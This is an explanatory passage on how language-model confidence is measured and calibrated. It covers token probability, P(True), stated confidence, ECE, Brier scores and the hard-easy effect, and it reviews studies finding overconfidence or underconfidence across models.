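# Overconfidence and underconfidence in language models, and how memorised answers and positional heuristics can cause them

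## What a language model's confidence is, and when it is calibrated

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones, so researchers try to assign each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the model's probability that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower. Suspected causes of miscalibration include reproducing answers from the training data without working them out for the question at hand, and favouring an option because of its position in a list.

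Trustworthy confidence would reduce the number of answers that need checking. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) describe showing high-confidence answers directly and checking, qualifying or withholding the rest. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the earlier example of self-driving cars, which should rely more on their other sensors when the network that detects obstacles has low confidence. They found that a 110-layer image classifier's confidence was far higher than its accuracy, while an older five-layer network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

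A base model has learned only to predict text, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as learning the distribution of language in a large corpus. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation, which often makes it less well calibrated. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more computation when it runs, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

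### Four readings of one answer

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in several ways, because no part of the model is labelled "confidence". The example for each is the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", which *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used to illustrate its prompts. The confidence values given for it below are invented.

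**Token probability.** A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the prompt offers (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and ends with "Answer:". If the model gives the label B a probability of 0.97, that is the token probability of its answer. Reading this probability needs no extra request to the model. In this format, the largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated over a wide range of multiple-choice tests.

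Without answer options, a model's token probabilities are harder to interpret as confidence. The probability is spread over "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low figure for any one of them may reflect a choice of wording more than doubt about the fact. Longer answers also get lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, corrected for length by taking the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, but found that the result still depended on the prompt. When they held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, the mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the bare question made the models look underconfident in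 18, and the original prompt made them look overconfident in all 20. A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is after a particular prompt, and treating it as confidence that the answer is correct is an interpretation.

A high token probability could reflect only a preference for an answer, not confidence that it is correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using models that take images as well as text. They set simple visual choices between two answers, controlled how strongly each image favoured one of them, and recorded the difference between the two answers' logits. Among equally difficult images, the model was right more often when the difference was larger. As the images became easier, the difference grew on the trials the model got right and shrank on those it got wrong. This pattern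 is expected if the difference tracks the evidence in each case, since the model should get an easy image wrong only by a narrow margin. In complex visual reasoning, the difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern did not appear. There is therefore good reason to treat token probability as a measure of the model's confidence in simple choices, but less reason to do so in harder reasoning.

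**The probability of "true".** One can also measure a model's confidence by showing it an answer and asking whether the answer is right, instead of measuring how probable the answer is as text. The prompt repeats the question, adds a proposed answer (for example, "Proposed Answer: George Washington"), and offers two replies, (A) True and (B) False. The measure of confidence is the probability the model gives to (A), which Kadavath and colleagues named P(True). A tokenizer may have several versions of each word, such as capitalised ones and ones with a leading space, so the procedure in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the common variants.

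P(True) largely avoids the problem of wording, because the model accepts or rejects the whole answer as one proposition, however it is phrased. But a model's own wrong answers look plausible to it, and Kadavath and colleagues found them harder for the model to judge than options written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Adding a few examples helped, mostly by improving calibration. Showing the model several other answers it had produced to the same question also helped.

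The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, which gives the model's **stated confidence**. A common prompt asks for a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1 that the guess is correct. The model might write "George Washington" and "0.98". This works on any system that returns text, including commercial ones that hide their token probabilities. But the "0.98" is also predicted text, and it need not match the token probability of "George Washington".

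Stated confidence can also be nearly constant. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked plainly for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. The figure also depends on how the question is asked. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and gave two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, equivalent requests for its probability. The replies differed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to move between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, which a user might use to decide whether to trust an answer or check it.

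**Agreement among repeated samples.** When a model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, the same question can yield different answers on different tries. The share of tries that give an answer is another measure of the model's confidence in it, so if 96 of 100 tries name Washington, that confidence is 0.96. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to the most frequent answer to each question in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model tested, and the two were roughly equal for the reasoning model o1-preview. The models' stated confidence on the same benchmark was consistently higher than their accuracy.

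Measuring agreement between repeated answers needs no access to the model's insides, but it takes many requests, and someone has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same. It also cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of these repeated errors was about where the ambulance originated. These numbers are small, but the limitation follows from the method, because sampling again varies a model's output without removing the errors it has learned.

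Agreement also comes close to measuring uncertainty, which is different from confidence. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence, which belongs to one specific answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all possible answers. If a model answers Washington in 60% of its replies, it is more uncertain when the other 40% are split among nine rivals than when they all name Adams.

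### Calibration and its measures

Guo and colleagues give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *p* from 0 to 1, the probability that an answer with confidence *p* is correct equals *p*:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration must hold at each level of confidence separately. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an analogy from the statistician Philip Dawid. A weather forecaster meets a minimal requirement if the average forecast equals the average frequency of rain. A much stricter requirement is that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on for every number the forecaster uses.

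Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 35 of those are right.

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Here mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the signed gap is 0, which meets the forecaster's minimal requirement. But the model was overconfident in the answers at 90%, of which 80% were right, and underconfident in those at 60%, of which 70% were right, and the two errors cancelled out.

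Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancelling. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the differences in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *B* is the number of bins, and *n_b*, acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are the size, accuracy and mean confidence of bin *b*. For the 100 answers, the sum is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10. Taking absolute values stops the errors from cancelling but also discards their direction, so ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If one bin held all 100 answers, ECE would be 0. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while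 Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each.

A reliability diagram shows the separate gaps between confidence and accuracy that ECE averages into one number. It plots accuracy against confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example gives one of each, with the first at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 and the second at confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7. As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few.

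The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. For the 100 answers, they add up to 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 35 × 0.16 + 15 × 0.36 = 19.5, so the Brier score is 0.195.

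Suppose a second model gives the same answers but attaches 75% confidence to every one. Its ECE is 0 because exactly 75% of its answers are right. Its Brier score is 0.1875, which is better than the first model's. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them.

It lacks discrimination, the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a right answer picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The constant model scores 0.5. The first model scores about 0.57, because its answers at 90% were right somewhat more often than its answers at 60%. If one kept that ordering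 and corrected the numbers, writing 80% for 90% and 70% for 60%, the result would beat both:

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.57 |
| 75% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.57 |

Both qualities affect the scores in the Brier column. Correcting the numbers lowers the score by 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 by which each group was off. No longer distinguishing between the two groups raises it by 0.0025. The constant model gets a better score than the first one because miscalibration happens to add more to the score in this example.

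Whether a model counts as overconfident depends partly on how its confidence is measured. On the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. When a second request asked for the probability that the answer was true, known as P(True), ECE rose to 0.075 and AUROC to 0.959. P(True) was therefore worse calibrated but, if anything, better at ranking, though with only eight errors the difference in ranking could easily be chance. DeepSeek's P(True) averaged 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909, which is clear underconfidence, but the confidence it stated along with its answers had an ECE of only 0.029. In other tests P(True) is the better calibrated measure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports an ECE of 0.134 for the small model Phi-2 when confidence comes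 from the average likelihood of the answer, and 0.064 when it comes from P(True).

All these measures assume that the answers are marked correctly. If a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that had been marked wrong automatically, and found errors such as the rejection of "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting these errors and removing one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909.

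### Accuracy, hallucination and wider uses of the word

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets half its answers right and assigns 50% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Most people would prefer a model that is right 95% of the time, even if it is miscalibrated because it always claims certainty.

Scores used to measure calibration can also depend on accuracy. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q* and has accuracy *a*. Its ECE is |*a* − *q*| and its Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). If two models always claim certainty and have accuracies of 90% and 60%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4, and so are their Brier scores. The more accurate model scores better even though both assign confidence identically. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of real models,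 Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

Kadavath and colleagues, however, saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The two findings are compatible, because low accuracy must produce a high ECE if the model's confidence stays high on every task, but need not if its confidence falls on the tasks it does badly.

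Hallucination, the usual name for a model's plausible falsehoods, is a separate concept, though the literature often blurs the distinction. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the word for confident incorrectness, where "confident" means the response does not openly express doubt. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited defined it this way. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, and four said their own work had done so.

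Even on this strict definition, calibration would not abolish hallucination. Of 50 answers at a perfectly calibrated 90%, about five are still wrong. Kalai and colleagues make a stronger argument about base models: good calibration brings some errors with it. Consider the birthday of an obscure person. If nothing in the training data settles the date, a calibrated model should spread its probability over the year, about 1/365 to each day. Any date it then produces is almost certainly false, even though the probability behind it was perfectly apt. For arbitrary facts of this kind they prove a lower bound on the rate of errors, which in outline is

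$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \text{small terms}$$

where *s* is the share of training examples made up of facts that appear exactly once, *δ* is a measure of miscalibration, and the small terms shrink as the training data and the number of possible wrong answers grow. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times over, and there the bound has no force, as the later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, points out.

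The *δ* in this bound compares the probability a model gives to text with the frequency of that text in training. It does so at a single threshold, so it is a weaker test than ECE. The argument also does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly and so be badly calibrated as measured by *δ*.

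The word "miscalibration" has lately been stretched well beyond confidence in answers. Hu and colleagues apply it to four kinds of failure:

- Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to match a requested distribution, as when GPT-4o, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, gives 7 more than 60% of the time.
- Semantic miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and correctness, as when a model firmly asserts that "strawberry" contains two Rs.
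- Distributional miscalibration is a loss of variety, where many valid outputs shrink to a few clichés.
- Metacognitive miscalibration is a misjudgement of the model's own competence, which can show itself in a thousand tokens of reasoning about 2 + 3.

They offer the scheme as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that the four failures share a single cause. Overconfidence and underconfidence in answers belong to the semantic kind. From here on, "miscalibration" refers only to that kind, a mismatch between confidence and correctness.

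## Telling overconfidence from underconfidence

Overconfidence is a systematic error that appears only over many answers, as a positive signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) too large to be chance. One wrong answer at 90% confidence does not make a model overconfident, because a well-calibrated model gets about one in ten such answers wrong. A measured gap applies only to the questions tested and the way they were asked, since the same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. Part of the gap can also come from the measurement itself.

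### Eleven models and a life table

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, which left them less room to pick the measure with the most striking result. Each model wrote its confidence as a number. Across all the sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

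That average combines opposite results. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, all the models except the small Llama 3.1 8B did very well and were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have reported it in people since the 1970s.

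Whether a problem is hard depends on the model. On the LSAT problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time with a mean confidence of 89%. The same problems were easy for o3, which was right 97% of the time with a mean confidence of 82%.

The LSAT and the SAT differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, it might guess 78 for an American man who has reached 25, and give a 35% probability that the guess is within five years.

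The true probability of success comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years, it is

$$P(\text{within } r) = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where *S_i* is the probability that a person of that sex who has reached the given age lives to age *i*, and *q_i* is the probability of dying at age *i* after reaching it. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve.

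With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Mean confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the true probability did.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150, but they were hardly better at guessing ages. Their guesses had an average 54.2% chance of success, compared with 52.8% for the chat models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The difference in calibration was mostly in how confidence responded to difficulty. In a regression of overconfidence on difficulty, a coefficient of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the chat models 0.732. Claude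 Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was practically the same whether it had to be right to within one year or 20.

Life tables are public, so some models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none from Claude Haiku 3. Recall may therefore explain part of the reasoning models' advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence in only one of 751 responses and still had an ECE of 0.040. The hard-easy effect also remained when they kept only the responses with no sign of the tables.

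### Where the hard-easy effect comes from

Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a model's confidence moves half as far as its accuracy, around a midpoint of 75%:

$$\text{confidence} = 75\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy} - 75\%)$$

The model then gives 65% confidence to questions with a true accuracy of 55%, and 85% confidence to questions with a true accuracy of 95%. It has no general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. It will look overconfident on any test where it scores below 75% and underconfident on any test where it scores above 75%, so the label depends as much on the test as on the model.

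Researchers disagree about why confidence responds so weakly. Michael and colleagues point to noise, meaning that confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, and to "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that the model lacks without any sign that they are missing.

The argument from noise comes from research on people. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev et al. (1994) examined two bodies of research with conflicting results. Studies in the first averaged people's judgements at each true probability and generally found underconfidence. Studies in the second grouped answers by stated confidence, counted how many in each group were right, and generally found overconfidence. Erev et al. reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both with a model that adds random error to people's true judgements.

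In an invented example, a model answers 400 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each question in one half and a 55% chance on each in the other. Its underlying estimate is always accurate, but in a quarter of cases it mistakenly writes the other value.

| How the answers are grouped | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a true chance of 95% | 85% | 95% | Underconfident |
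| Questions with a true chance of 55% | 65% | 55% | Overconfident |
| Answers with a stated confidence of 95% | 95% | 85% | Overconfident |
| Answers with a stated confidence of 55% | 55% | 65% | Underconfident |

The first two rows show a hard-easy effect of exactly the size that the formula above gives. The last two rows come from the same 400 answers but lead to the opposite conclusion at each end of the scale. The overall signed gap is zero, but users still have a problem, because answers marked 95% are right only 85% of the time. The error comes only from the step that turns the underlying judgement into a number.

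Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, went further and argued that most of the effect in people is a statistical artefact. They reviewed experiments with two-option general knowledge questions, where confidence runs from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They identified two sources of the artefact besides the regression that Erev et al. described.

Even a perfectly calibrated person can show a hard-easy effect, appearing overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, for two reasons. The first is that confidence is reported on a scale from 50% to 100%, so any error must lower it when the right figure is 100% and raise it when the right figure is 50%. The second is that accuracy is used to measure both how hard a test is and how far confidence is from accuracy. Suppose a person's true accuracy and confidence are both 75% on four tests,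 but luck in the choice of questions produces scores of 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. Confidence minus score is then −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, so the person appears underconfident on the two tests that look easier and overconfident on the two that look harder.

Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own datasets for these two problems. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each point of accuracy gained. After the correction, it fell by only 0.20 points for each point gained, with a margin of error of 0.27, so the remaining effect could have been zero.

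Juslin and colleagues also found that much human overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. In 95 samples of questions that experimenters had selected, mean confidence was 73% and accuracy 64%. In 35 samples drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world, mean confidence was again 73% but accuracy was 72%. Quiz writers like surprising facts, on which a sensible rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Difficulty alone did not explain the difference, because among hard samples with the same accuracy of 65%, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

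These objections only partly apply to language models. LifeEval avoids the problem of luck because its accuracy is a computed probability. The ends of the scale could explain some of the excess confidence at a true probability of 9.6%, but not why the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5% over the whole test when their chance of success averaged 52.8%, since errors near the middle of the scale can be in either direction.

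Juslin and colleagues also proposed that a real bias should produce overconfidence even where accuracy is above 75% and the artefacts would produce underconfidence. They found no study of people with randomly drawn questions that met this criterion. Some language models do show this pattern. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, nine of the 11 models studied by Michael and colleagues were overconfident by 8 to 15 points, despite accuracy between 78% and 86%. BoolQ is not a random sample of all possible questions, and errors in its answer key would inflate the gap between confidence and accuracy. Still, the key would have to be wrong on roughly a tenth of the questions to remove a gap of that size. Noise and the ends of the scale probably contribute to the hard-easy effect in models, but many of the models also have a real bias towards overconfidence.

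### Why studies reach different verdicts

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that all five models they tested were overconfident. They used logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 10,000 yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. Accuracy ranged from 35% for GPT-3.5 to 73% for o1. Mean confidence was 94% or 95% for four of the models and 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 22 to 59 points, and nearly all the variation in this gap came from differences in accuracy.

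This is partly because the questions were hard. Even the best model scored below 75%. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, which suggests that many questions misled it rather than merely exceeding its knowledge. Juslin and colleagues would expect people to be overconfident on such questions too. But people who answered a subset of them were right 66% of the time with a mean confidence of 70%, a gap of only 4 points.

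The people and the models also erred in different ways. When a person's confidence was 10 points lower, their accuracy was about 5 points lower, as expected from random error. (In the 400-question example, stated confidence differs by 40 points and accuracy by only 20.) When GPT-4o's confidence was 10 points lower, its accuracy was about 26 points lower. Random error around a sound judgement cannot produce so steep a slope, which indicates that GPT-4o kept its confidence in a narrow band near the top of the scale even when its accuracy varied widely.

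Sun and colleagues also found that people who saw a model's answer before revising their own became 5.6 to 7 points more accurate, but their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points instead, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, looked for the hard-easy effect in language models. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level, and compared the results with earlier data on people. Like people, the models tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty, and for Llama and Claude it hardly changed at all. When GPT-4o was simply asked for an answer and a confidence,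 it was right 95% of the time on high school biology, with an ECE of 0.029, and 35% of the time on expert chemistry, with an ECE of 0.485.

Results for newer models in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) are more mixed. The benchmark consists of 200 multiple-choice questions, written by hand and kept private. They cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

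Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, mainly because it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types.

Better models are one reason for the underconfidence here, since Opus 4.6 used the whole range of the scale and was visibly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The design may also have contributed, because the prompt explained that 25 means a random guess among four options, which gave the models a low number to fall back on. They used it on the unknowable questions, yet the better models answered far more than a quarter of them correctly. If nobody could know the answers, some of the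 options must have been easier to guess than the author intended, and the apparent underconfidence on those questions is partly a result of how the author wrote them.

Developers publish little that would show whether current models are overconfident or underconfident. Hu and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of major releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. The GPT-4 report was the last to include calibration curves. Some later reports give accuracy on factual questions, but none compares that accuracy with the model's confidence.

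Outside tests of models from the second half of 2026 are small, and whether they find overconfidence or underconfidence again varies with the difficulty of the task. In the hardest test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give its probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. Its mean confidence was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%) of the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, with proofs or counterexamples that the team formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

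The design explains part of that gap. The model could not give a confidence below 50%, and it solved only 10.3% of the problems, so the gap had to be at least about 40 points. The request for 100 such problems may also have led the model to include some that it would otherwise have left out. The model was better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chances of settling them. It settled three of the eight to which it gave a confidence in the 80s and two of the 42 to which it gave one in the 50s, and the AUROC over all 87 was 0.714.

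Models can look well calibrated on an easy test. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) included a quiz on reading values from images of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both answered 97.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was close to its accuracy, at 97.9%, while Fable 5 was underconfident, at 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 97.8% and an accuracy of 84.3%. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants.

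Recent models still make confident errors on misleading questions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to infer an author's age from a piece of writing, and several treated writing style as evidence of age. The models that made this mistake most severely were 73% to 88% confident. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. This is one narrow task, but it resembles the selected questions of Juslin and colleagues, on which a usually helpful cue is misleading.

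### When the errors of two groups cancel

Pooling results from different tests can hide both overconfidence and underconfidence, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 in the study by Michael and colleagues. On 86 LSAT problems, the model's mean confidence was 71.4% and its accuracy 45.3%, so it was overconfident by 26 points. On 173 SAT questions, its mean confidence was 82.6% and its accuracy 98.8%, so it was underconfident by 16 points. Over all 259 questions, its mean confidence was only 2 points below its accuracy, which would make it look well calibrated.

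Group-wise calibration rules this out. It requires that confidence match accuracy within each identifiable group *g* of questions, at every level *p*:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p$$

Calibration within each group of questions is stricter than ordinary calibration, and ECE does not test it. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 history questions and gets 95 right, and gives 80% confidence to 100 chemistry questions and gets 65 right. Overall, 160 of 200 answers (80%) are right, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model is underconfident by 15 points in history and overconfident by 15 points in chemistry. Questions can also be grouped by language, type or the position of the right answer in a list of options.

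The groups of questions must be identifiable before anyone knows which of the model's answers are right. Every model is overconfident on the questions it got wrong and underconfident on those it got right, unless its confidence was 0% or 100%. A group of "hard" questions made up of the model's own failures will therefore make it look overconfident because of how the questions were chosen. Judging difficulty from a source other than the model's own answers, such as a life table or the results of other models, avoids this problem.

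When groups of questions differ in difficulty, miscalibration caused by difficulty can also look like the effect of some other feature. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares models on exam questions in English and in African languages. English has the advantage over the full set, but the models also find the English questions easier. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC for English fell to 0.54, below the 0.60 for the African languages. The African-language answers were also better calibrated than these hard English ones (ECE lower by 0.09), because the models answered many of the hardest English questions confidently but wrongly. Much of the apparent effect of language is therefore due to difficulty.

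### Choices that change the verdict

The number of bins affects ECE but not the signed gap. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten equal-width bins and also computed a smoothed version of ECE that has no bins. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.069 with bins and 0.059 without, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.086 with bins and 0.115 without, so the difference between the two models more than tripled.

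With few questions, ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. If 200 answers fall evenly into ten bins, each bin holds 20. In a bin at 80% confidence, 16 answers should be right, but chance alone moves the accuracy about 7 points away from 80% on average. These random misses add up in ECE, so an ECE of 0.07 on 200 questions may reflect little real miscalibration. The signed gap is less affected because random misses in opposite directions cancel.

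Wrong answer keys make models look overconfident, and this effect is largest for the best models. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time with 95% confidence will have a measured accuracy of about 90% and appear overconfident by 5 points. If the same model reported 90% confidence, it would be underconfident by 5 points but appear perfectly calibrated. In a separate test of questions about financial documents, Sánchez checked the 41 questions against their source documents and found that two, about 5%, were defective. Several of the study's conclusions also depended on how the grading program matched answers.

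Errors of this size matter little when the gap is very large. Khaitan and colleagues audited their conjectures and removed eight that were already settled when the model gave its confidence, two that they had misstated and three that had no clear true-or-false form. This changed the number settled from 13 of 100 to 9 of 87 and widened the gap from 49 points to 51.

Small changes of wording usually move confidence by only a few points. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using equivalent prompts, and most of the methods gave similar figures as long as the answer kept its meaning. Changing the task has a larger effect. On expert chemistry, Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.485 to 0.374 by asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and to 0.161 by asking how many of ten questions it could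 answer, without answering them. The 0.161 figure is not strictly comparable, because a single estimate for ten questions averages out some of the errors on each.

The same change made calibration worse where the questions were easy. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B was right 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171. A prompt that lowers confidence everywhere will therefore look like an improvement if it is tested only on hard questions. Xu and colleagues also told the models to take on a role, and the models gave higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", with similar accuracy.

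Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on what its confidence is supposed to predict. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two targets. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of one particular answer. Capability calibration compares it with the share of right answers the model would give if it answered the same question many times. The two are the same for a program that always gives the same answer, but they can differ for language models, which usually draw their words at random.

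Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly in 70% of its attempts, and its confidence is 0.7. As a statement about capability this is perfect, and the squared error is 0. Scored against single answers, the squared error is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that the two Brier scores always differ by the variance of correctness. If *μ_i* is the success rate on question *i* and *N* is the number of questions, then

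$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \text{average Brier}_{\text{response}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\,(1-\mu_i)$$

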